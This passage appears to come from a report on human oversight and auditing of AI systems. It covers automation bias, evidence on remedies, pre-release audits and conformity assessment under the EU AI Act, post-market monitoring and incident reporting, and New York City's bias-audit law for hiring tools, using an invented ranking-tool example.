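People who use AI agents tend to stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures don't show whether experienced users caught more of the agent's mistakes.

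### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher who studies government algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can cause harm. Some of his evidence comes from an experiment he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, participants judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

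In 2022, Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. In his view, requiring oversight therefore gives little protection, but it makes a doubtful system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without showing that it is good enough. He writes that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the harm (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

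Wilson and colleagues extend the complaint to companies. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, and advise anyone who sees it to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is of that effect.

The knee scans show that the claim about what people can do is too sweeping. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected without the promise of oversight. The Polish case fits it rather well. The profiles began as advice and clerks had the final say, but the clerks changed almost none of them.

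This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to the policies Green studied, because providers of high-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, and can't use human review as a substitute. It applies more to Article 22 of the GDPR, which doesn't cover an employer's decision at all if a person really takes part in it, however bad the tool is.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public would review both before the system was used. This seems right for welfare profiling. A private employer could at least ask the ranking tool's provider for the same evidence before buying it.

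### Who takes the blame?

Overseers may also take the blame for failures that they had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but this one protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator's reputation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Union's data protection supervisor, takes up the idea and warns organisations against using oversight to deflect accountability.

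In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that she was distracted by her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes with automation.

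In the calculation above, 585 wrong decisions remain after review, all recorded under the reviewer's name. The system made 300 of these errors, and the reviewer failed to stop them. Whether that is the reviewer's fault depends on whether anyone could have caught them in the time available.

This challenges the argument that oversight is valuable because a person can answer for the outcome. That argument holds only if the person had a fair chance to prevent the harm. Recruiters face no fines under the AI Act, but their employer can discipline them. Poland's clerks had reason to think that departing from the computer's decision was riskier than following it. An employer that wants honest oversight should treat a well-reasoned override as good work even if it turns out to be wrong.

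### Which remedies have evidence?

Defenders of oversight reply that most failures come from poor design and working conditions, and that both can improve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of an expert seminar, argues that people, technology and organisation have to be designed together. That is plausible, but the evidence for particular measures is uneven. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of reviews, found that the earlier reviews mostly recommend remedies without evaluating how well they work.

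A randomised trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) supports **warnings about individual outputs**. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method depends on the other models not sharing the first one's mistakes. If they all mark down job applicants for career breaks, a ranking tool that does the same would get a green light.

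**Judging first** also has experimental support. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before they took the AI's advice, for example by giving their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so providers that want satisfied customers may be slow to adopt them.

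The evidence that **explanations** help is weaker than their popularity suggests. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised study of US hospital clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered accuracy, and explanatory marked-up images did not prevent the harm. *AutoAnalysis*, however, associates explanations with larger gains over people working alone.

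**Feedback** may be what makes explanations useful. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When they got both, the combination did better by 0.30. The second estimate comes from only 24 results, the true difference could be zero, and none of the studies varied the feedback. The idea is plausible, though, because people can't learn from explanations when to distrust a system if they never find out when it was wrong.

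Recruiters get little feedback on their decisions, since an employer hardly ever finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Planting test cases with known answers among the real ones can help. Airport security has done this for years. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener then learns that it was a test. An employer that did this in live hiring would have to remove the planted applications before one took a real interview slot.

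Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to buy. In the Pakistan trial, bad advice still influenced physicians after 20 hours of training. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

**Withholding doubtful outputs** has shown promise, but only in simulations. The knee researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead than to correct would cut automation bias by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that this approach helps if the human is better than the AI, but not if the AI is better.

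Giving Poland's clerks and Cigna's doctors more time is an obvious remedy, and the EU's data protection supervisor recommends it. None of the experiments described here tested how much extra time would help.

In 2023, Johann Laux proposed relying less on the individual overseer through "institutionalised distrust", an idea borrowed from the way democracies guard against bad officials. Overseers would have to give reasons, serve for limited periods and take important decisions together, and others could review what they did. A supermarket chain might rotate the colleague who checks the logs and let someone outside recruitment reopen a rejection. These checks don't require any single overseer to be unusually alert or fair, which is an advantage given the results of the hiring experiment. But nobody seems to have tested the full set of checks on AI oversight, and committee members who all see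 the same score may all make the same mistake.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the hiring experiment. It recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions for bias and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

### Testing the overseer

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an inspector could check oversight, using a checklist or testing the overseers. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. This costs little, but an organisation can tick every box without catching any errors. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while testers count how many bad outputs the overseers notice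 and correct.

Such tests need people who know how to run experiments, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Fairness is especially hard to test because testers can't count unfair outputs until someone has chosen a measure of fairness. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer. That seems too lenient for hiring, since the checklist is most likely to look fine in offices where recruiters approve the system's outputs without checking them.

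A good test has to measure both h, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and f, the share of right outputs that they overturn. If it counts only how many planted errors a recruiter catches, someone who overturns every ranking scores 100%. The errors should also be about as rare as in real work. A chain with ten recruiters could give each of them 100 old applications, with 50 wrong outputs spread among the 1,000 files. At three minutes a file, this takes each recruiter five hours. If the team catches 25 of the 50 errors and overturns 19 of the 950 right outputs, h is 50% and f is 2%. Review then removes 25 errors and adds 19, a net gain of only six, and another test could easily show a net loss. The chain would learn little about any one recruiter, who sees only about five errors, but it would have a reason to change how the team works before relying on the team's review.

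## What is audited before an AI system is put into use?

If a recruitment team misses half of an AI tool's errors, the tool needs to make few of them. The best time to count those errors is before release, when the provider can still redesign or drop the product and no applicant has lost an interview because of them.

An audit before deployment can examine the organisation's processes, the model, or the whole system in its intended setting. For example, a software company might buy access to a large language model and build the ranking tool around it. Auditors of the company's processes would ask whether it has a procedure for bias testing, who is responsible for it and what records they kept. Auditors of the model would measure how well it interprets CVs. Auditors of the system would run the complete tool, from the software that reads the files to the shortlist cut-off, on applications like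 those a supermarket chain receives.

Any of these can look fine while another has problems. A company with excellent procedures may buy a model that is weak in Polish, and a strong model may get its input from a file reader that drops the second page of every CV. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, call organisational and technical audits complementary and point out that some of the AI Act's requirements concern how companies behave and others concern the properties of a system.

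### Five stages of an internal audit

Much current practice resembles a method that Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Outside researchers had already found serious faults in commercial products, such as face analysis software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But outsiders usually see only a product's outputs, and only after launch, while employees can examine the training data and intermediate versions of the model and intervene earlier.

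The method uses checklists and failure analysis from aviation, record-keeping from the medical device industry, and access to staff and documents from financial auditing. Raji and her co-authors illustrate it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants software that screens for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth camera that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for and which principles it has to meet. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, drawing on independent experts and people from marginalised groups. They hardly touch the system itself.
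2. Mapping: they record who built what, interview the engineers and start a "failure modes and effects analysis", a list of the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. A false alarm about child abuse can separate a family, and a missed case can cost a child's life. The smile camera may ignore autistic people, or people from cultures where one doesn't smile in photographs.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the engineers should have produced. These include a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from, and a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. For the smile camera, the records show that about 78% of the people in the training photos were 45 or younger.
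4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, starting with the worst risks on their list, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and file the whole history of the design. The smile camera can go ahead with more varied training photos and a screen that asks for consent. The child abuse project may end here.

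Ordinary quality control would rarely lead to that last outcome, because software can work as specified and still be a bad idea. However, the audit team only advises management, which makes the decision. Raji and her co-authors describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which managers with a launch date are unlikely to welcome.

The paper leaves open how close to equal a system's results for different groups must be before auditors can accept it. Safety engineers set a limit below which they tolerate a risk, and the paper suggests that ethics could develop something similar, but it proposes no figure. It also concedes that internal auditors share their employer's interests.

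### Ethics-based auditing and capAI

Raji's method is an early example of ethics-based auditing, a structured check of whether an organisation or system is consistent with ethical principles chosen in advance. These principles can go further than the law. For his doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through such an audit with an outside firm. The main difficulties were familiar from corporate governance, such as getting decentralised departments to work to common standards, deciding which systems to include and measuring whether anything had improved. He concluded that these audits have significant limitations but do help organisations find and reduce some risks. This evidence is modest because it comes largely from one company, which also funded the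 research.

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022), which Mökander also co-wrote, sets out a procedure for companies that assess themselves under the AI Act. The procedure is designed to produce three documents: a confidential review protocol, a summary for the EU's public database, and an optional scorecard for customers. The protocol has 40 items, which run from the design of a system to its retirement.

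One item requires the project manager to define performance criteria. Floridi and his co-authors want this done before any software development starts, because people under pressure to finish are tempted to explain away a poor result. Without such a rule, the provider of the ranking tool could calculate all six fairness measures from the earlier example and then claim it had been aiming for the two that came out equal.

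The protocol's weakness is that it relies on managers for its answers. The project manager or the senior manager responsible for AI answers every question about the design stage and data preparation, and several items need only a short description as evidence. *capAI* describes auditing as independent of day-to-day management, so a company that only has these managers fill in the form has not carried out an audit.

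The procedure is also out of date in places, since it follows the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. The harmonised standard EN 18286 now covers much of the organisational side. For recruitment, the most detailed successor is a toolkit that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues published in November 2026 in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and split Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. A provider has to satisfy all 94 items. They have not yet studied how the toolkit performs in real companies, and no job applicants or civil society groups helped write it.

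### From the risk file to the CE mark

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete roughly these steps before release, though several overlap in practice.

1. **Risk management file.** The provider lists the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It chooses measures against them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
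2. **Data checks.** Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider also examines them for bias. If development involves no training of a model, these duties cover only the test data.
3. **Testing.** The provider tests the system against measures and thresholds that it has set beforehand. They must suit the intended purpose, but the Act doesn't give any figures.
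4. **Technical documentation.** This file describes the system's purpose, design choices, data, oversight measures and known limits, and contains signed and dated test reports. The provider keeps it for ten years. The 2026 amendments simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
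5. **Conformity assessment.** The provider or a notified body compares the system and the provider's quality management with the Act's requirements.
6. **Declaration.** The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and thereby takes responsibility for the system's compliance.
7. **CE marking.** The provider attaches the mark, in digital form if the product is only software.
8. **Registration.** For most of the uses on the Act's sensitive list, the provider enters itself and the system in an EU database, much of which the public can search.

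*How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments*, an article from the accountants' association ICAEW, quotes a speaker who calls the assessment "quite a big bundle of requirements". Completing it doesn't shield the provider from claims for damages if the product turns out to be defective.

### Annex VI or Annex VII?

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. The provider checks itself under Annex VI, or a notified body checks it under Annex VII. Which procedure applies depends on what the AI system is used for.

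| High-risk use | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and managing workers; education; access to credit, insurance and public benefits; critical infrastructure; law enforcement; migration; courts and elections | Annex VI |
| Biometrics, such as remote identification or emotion recognition | Either annex if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise Annex VII |
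| AI in products under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys | The procedure in the law on that product |

The choice for biometrics is not yet available in practice. Without harmonised standards for the system itself, a provider of face recognition software would need a notified body. If the customer is a police, migration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

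A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, has access to the datasets, and can demand more tests or run its own. If no other check is enough to decide whether the system complies, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. If it refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits.

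Annex VI does not provide for return visits like these. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, consider this a serious gap. A system that keeps learning may drift, and an opaque one is hard to predict from a single inspection, so they think assessors must also see how the organisation handles surprises over time. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves assessors, but write in a personal capacity.

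Jacobs and his co-authors find similar gaps in the procedures for products. Some procedures cover a specimen of the product but not the maker's quality management, while another can cover only quality management. They want both to be assessed for AI. They also find that AI in most custom-made medical devices isn't classed as high-risk, even where a failure could kill, because medical device law doesn't require an outside assessment of those devices.

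### A finding that should stop the release

The provider's internal auditors might ask the following questions about the ranking tool. The questions are adapted from Punzi and colleagues' toolkit, and the results are invented.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which features of a CV does the tool treat as signs of a good worker? | The instructions given to the model; new scores for the same CVs with one feature removed | Experience and qualifications count most, and hobbies have no effect |
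| Do results differ between groups? | Hit rates on 200 old applications | 80% for women and for men |
| Can recruiters see why an applicant scored low? | The reasons on the screen; a trial with recruiters | Yes, in most cases |
| What if the supplier changes the model? | Version records; a fallback | The version is fixed, and the provider repeats its tests before switching |
| Do the instructions describe the limits of the test data? | The draft instructions; a breakdown of the test data | No, and only three of the 200 applicants had a foreign diploma |

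Three applicants are too few to show how the tool treats foreign diplomas, so the auditors build a test. They write 200 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a local diploma and the other an equivalent foreign one. Before running the test, they decide that the shortlisting rates for the two versions may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

The tool shortlists 50% of the CVs with local diplomas (100 of 200) and 31% of those with foreign ones (62 of 200). In 40 pairs only the local version is shortlisted, and in two pairs only the foreign version is. If the diploma made no difference, those 42 pairs should split about evenly. The auditors trace the fault to the file reader, which doesn't recognise many foreign certificates and reports them as missing.

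The 19-point gap should stop the release. It is almost four times the limit, and because it mostly affects people who grew up abroad, it could amount to unlawful discrimination. A recruiter is also unlikely to notice it, because the affected applicants are near the bottom of the list. By contrast, a tool that couldn't open scanned CVs but flagged every one for a recruiter to read could reasonably go on sale with a note in the manual.

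The fault barely shows in the average figures. Suppose people with foreign diplomas make up 5% of suitable applicants, and the tool finds 50% of them and 80% of everyone else. Its overall hit rate is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%, only 1.5 percentage points below the 80% it would reach without the fault. An audit of the company's processes would have found a proper procedure for bias testing, and an audit of the language model would have found nothing wrong with it. Only a test of the whole system reveals the fault. After the repair, the auditors should write new test pairs, because engineers could otherwise fix only how the tool handles the certificates in the original test.

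### When another company owns the model

A provider that builds on someone else's language model is responsible for a system it can only partly examine. Model developers must give full technical documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they only have to give a shorter, more general version to companies that build on their models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does little to reduce this difference, according to Punzi and colleagues. The AI Act also requires a written agreement between supplier and provider on information and technical access. It provides for voluntary template terms for these agreements, but the AI Office has not published any.

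A closed model is a poor excuse for missing the diploma fault, because the paired test only requires submitting CVs and reading the results. Without access to the model's internals, the provider mostly loses the ability to explain a result or to look for faults that nobody thought to test for. With an open model it could, for example, trace which words in a CV lowered the score. The provider's data checks may cover only the test data, and the supplier need not show it the data the model learned from.

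The toolkit marks which kinds of evidence are available only with open models, so a provider can see early on what evidence it would lose by choosing a proprietary one. Punzi and colleagues note that proprietary models tend to perform better, so the provider has to weigh performance against evidence. But if it can't obtain the evidence for a binding requirement, it should choose another model.

### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

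The provider assesses a product for its intended purpose, often before knowing who will buy it. Article 27 of the Act also requires certain deployers to assess how the system will affect the people they deal with. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

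Before first use, the deployer describes

- the process in which it will use the system,
- how long and how often it will use it,
- which groups of people it is likely to affect,
- the specific risks of harm to them,
- how people will oversee the system, and
- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

Suppose the diploma fault had gone undetected, and a public hospital used the tool to hire nurses. If 40% of its suitable applicants trained abroad, the overall hit rate would fall to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. That is a drop of 12 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the supermarket chain. The hospital is also much better placed than the provider to know where its nurses trained.

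The hospital must send its results to the market surveillance authority, but doesn't have to wait for approval. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which a deployer must give up its plans, so the assessment does less to prevent harm than its name suggests. Its main use may be as evidence in court, where a hospital that had recorded the risk to foreign-trained nurses and done nothing about it would have difficulty defending its inaction.

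The supermarket chain doesn't have to do any of this, because it is a private employer that sells groceries. It would normally still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, since the tool profiles applicants. That assessment also covers risks to people's rights, and if a high risk remains despite the chain's precautions, the chain has to consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

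### Is self-assessment good enough?

Critics object that under Annex VI the provider sets the pass threshold, assesses its own system and signs the declaration of conformity. With a limit of 20 points instead of 5, the ranking tool would have passed with its 19-point gap, and no provision of the Act rules out a limit of 20. In 2021, Mökander and colleagues had already called for the draft Act to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and strengthen the safeguards for internal checks.

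Defenders of self-assessment point to decades of product safety law, under which makers of many ordinary goods assess their own products. The Commission's guide to EU product rules advises legislators to choose the least onerous procedure, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that it also tells them to consider the type of product and its hazards. Self-assessment works much better where there is a detailed standard to assess against. A laboratory can establish whether a toy contains too much lead, but the bias of a tool that ranks applicants depends partly on who applies, and no standard yet defines how much bias is too much.

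Most of the burden that the EU's AI Act places on providers of high-risk systems comes from the duties themselves, not from having an outside body check them. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 2% to 4% of its value. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, but a provider needs one whether it assesses itself or uses an outside body. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time. The burden of the duties supports that complaint, but it doesn't show that an outside check is too expensive, although waiting for one could be costly for a small company.

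The best argument for self-assessment is the shortage of assessors, though there is little direct evidence on how many qualified AI assessors exist. After the EU tightened its medical device rules in 2017, it had to extend deadlines in 2023, to as late as the end of 2028, partly because notified bodies couldn't get through the work. The AI Act's recitals cite certifiers' limited experience as a reason to restrict outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Act also lets the Commission later require outside assessment under Annex VII for hiring tools and the other listed uses, taking into account the capacity of notified bodies. A shortage therefore justifies self-assessment at first, but not indefinitely.

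Requiring a notified body to assess every hiring tool today would also achieve less than critics hope. The assessor would notice a missing test or an unrepresentative dataset, which is valuable. But if a provider had openly chosen a limit of 20 points, the assessor would have no agreed figure to compare it with, and the provider would be paying the assessor's fee. The criteria need to come first. Until then, the EU could require providers of hiring tools to publish their thresholds and test results in the database, and authorities could repeat the tests on a random sample of tools. That would need far fewer assessors, and a provider would have to defend a 20-point limit in public.

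## What is audited once an AI system is in use?

Suppose the provider repairs the file reader, the ranking tool passes its new tests and the supermarket chain starts to use it. The test results describe how the tool performed on the day of the tests, with the CVs the auditors had. Conditions then start to change, even if the software stays the same.

The data may change first. Once applicants learn that a program ranks them, many will have a chatbot rewrite their CVs to match the job advert, and a score that used to reflect experience will partly reflect who used a chatbot. The way people use the tool changes too. A recruiter who checks rejected files in the first month may stop after finding nothing wrong with the first fifty. Managers who have a score for everyone hired since the spring may start using the scores to decide whom to promote, although nobody tested the tool for that purpose.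 Repeating the original tests on the original CVs would not reveal any of these changes.

In one respect, a tool is harder to audit in use than before release. Before release, experienced recruiters could judge which of 200 old applicants were suitable. Once the tool is in use, the chain finds out how well the people it hires do their jobs, but not whether the 380 people it rejected were suitable. Its records are enough to calculate selection rates, but to calculate hit rates it would have to pay someone to read a random sample of the rejected files.

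### Logs and monitoring under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks and major changes to the system. The Act prescribes their contents only for remote biometric identification, where they must include the time of each use and the people who checked the match. The provider of the ranking tool could therefore log every score and every click by the recruiter, or little more than the times when somebody ran the program. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

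Under Article 72, the provider must also carry out post-market monitoring, which means continuing to collect and review evidence on how its system performs in use. It must do this actively and systematically, following a written plan, rather than wait for complaints. But its customers hold most of the evidence. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and to inform the provider "where relevant", which is vague enough that a busy employer could send nothing. A provider that wants this evidence should ask for it in the sales contract.

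It needs them because a single employer often has too few cases to notice a fault. Suppose the chain gets 100 applications a month from people with foreign diplomas, and the tool normally shortlists 5% of them. An update then halves that rate, from about five people a month to two or three. Even without a fault, the tool would shortlist two or fewer in about one month in eight, so one bad month is weak evidence of one. After six months, the chain would expect to have shortlisted 30 people but find about 15, and a shortfall that large would happen by chance less than once in 500. A provider with six such customers could have equally strong evidence after one month if they all sent their figures.

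By then the chain would have used the faulty update for half a year, and its earliest logs would be reaching the end of the minimum storage period. A smaller employer might delete its logs before it had enough cases to detect a fault.

The Act does require action once somebody finds a problem. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An employer that has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights even when recruiters follow the instructions must suspend its use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority.

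### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Serious incidents must be reported to the authorities quickly. According to the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on reporting, the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

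Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A final deadline also runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Final deadline after awareness |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
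| A death that the system may have caused | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete, with details to follow, according to *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The provider must then investigate and, until it has informed the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. An employer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

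These rules suit a crash or a power cut better than a hiring tool. The diploma fault could well be a serious incident, because EU law prohibits indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. But there is no single event to report. One baker's rejection does not prove discrimination, and the evidence builds up over months until somebody decides that it is strong enough. The provider could argue that it became "aware" only when its analysts finished their report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns more generally that the threshold for a serious incident will be hard to apply uniformly.

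It is also unclear which deadline applies. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated. If the provider sells the faulty tool in five countries, it may have two days to report instead of fifteen.

For recruitment tools, the reporting duties will only matter from December 2027.

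### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

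The employer is responsible for getting the audit done, although the software company often arranges it. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the software company, or has a financial interest in either. The company that commissions the audit may still pay for it.

The central figure is the impact ratio:

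impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the earlier example, the tool selected 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb in US employment practice since 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although an applicant's lawyer could cite the figure in a discrimination case.

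Auditors calculate the ratio for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, but not for age or disability. The employer then publishes on its website the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants, and the selection rates and ratios. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and rises to $1,500 for repeated violations. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

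A single ratio can't capture all the conflicting measures of fairness, and the city's version has two further weaknesses. One is that when a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, not the share that reaches the shortlist. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The published ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and four women, women have a quarter of the men's chance of an interview.

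The other weakness comes from combining data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for failing to distinguish ratios for single positions from ratios for pooled data. The city's worked example seems to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. The following invented figures show how much pooling can hide.

| Job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
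|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Driver | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool disadvantages men who want to bake and women who want to drive, yet the combined figure looks ideal. Calculating a separate ratio for each job would reveal both problems, but many jobs attract too few applicants for a reliable ratio. Auditors could report the combined figure along with separate ratios for every job that has enough applicants.

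Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected and analysed audits under the law and raise related problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They say that other cities should, among other things, cover a wider range of groups and use more reliable data. Both work for Eticas.ai, an audit firm that has built software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in more thorough requirements. Their point about coverage still holds, because the published ratios don't show how a tool treats older or disabled applicants.

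### How many employers comply?

In the best-known study of the law, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because many may not have used such a tool. Others may have used one but decided that the law didn't apply, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore put itself outside the law's scope by calling the score one factor among several, and nobody can tell from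 its website whether that description is true. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where a document is missing and an outsider can't know whether the employer had to publish it.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.80. The audited tools may have been good, but the published reports probably give too favourable a picture, because an employer with a ratio of 0.40 has every reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law never covered it. The AI Act is stricter about which tools it covers, since a provider can't escape the high-risk category just because a recruiter makes the final decision.

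The city's own checks found even less. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In a December 2025 audit, Thomas DiNapoli, the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York State, examined the department's enforcement between July 2023 and mid-2025. His auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. These cases were only potential because the auditors also worked from public information and could not be sure which tools the companies used. Still, the gap between one and 17 is hard to explain by cautious interpretation alone. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

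The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, but so few complaints are poor evidence that employers are complying. Applicants often don't know that a tool screened them, as DiNapoli's office explained in an announcement reposted by the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints could also get lost, since about three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line never reached the right agency.

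Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the agency committed to adopting most of them. They expect stronger and more structured enforcement. Better handling of complaints will help little if applicants still don't know what to complain about, so it would be more important for the agency to open cases on its own initiative. It could ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

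### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

New York largely leaves employers to decide whether they need an audit. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, avoids this problem because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. If one fails to publish a report, anyone can see that it is missing. LinkedIn is one of the designated platforms, so the audits cover a service that influences which job adverts people see, but not the tools employers use to rank applicants.

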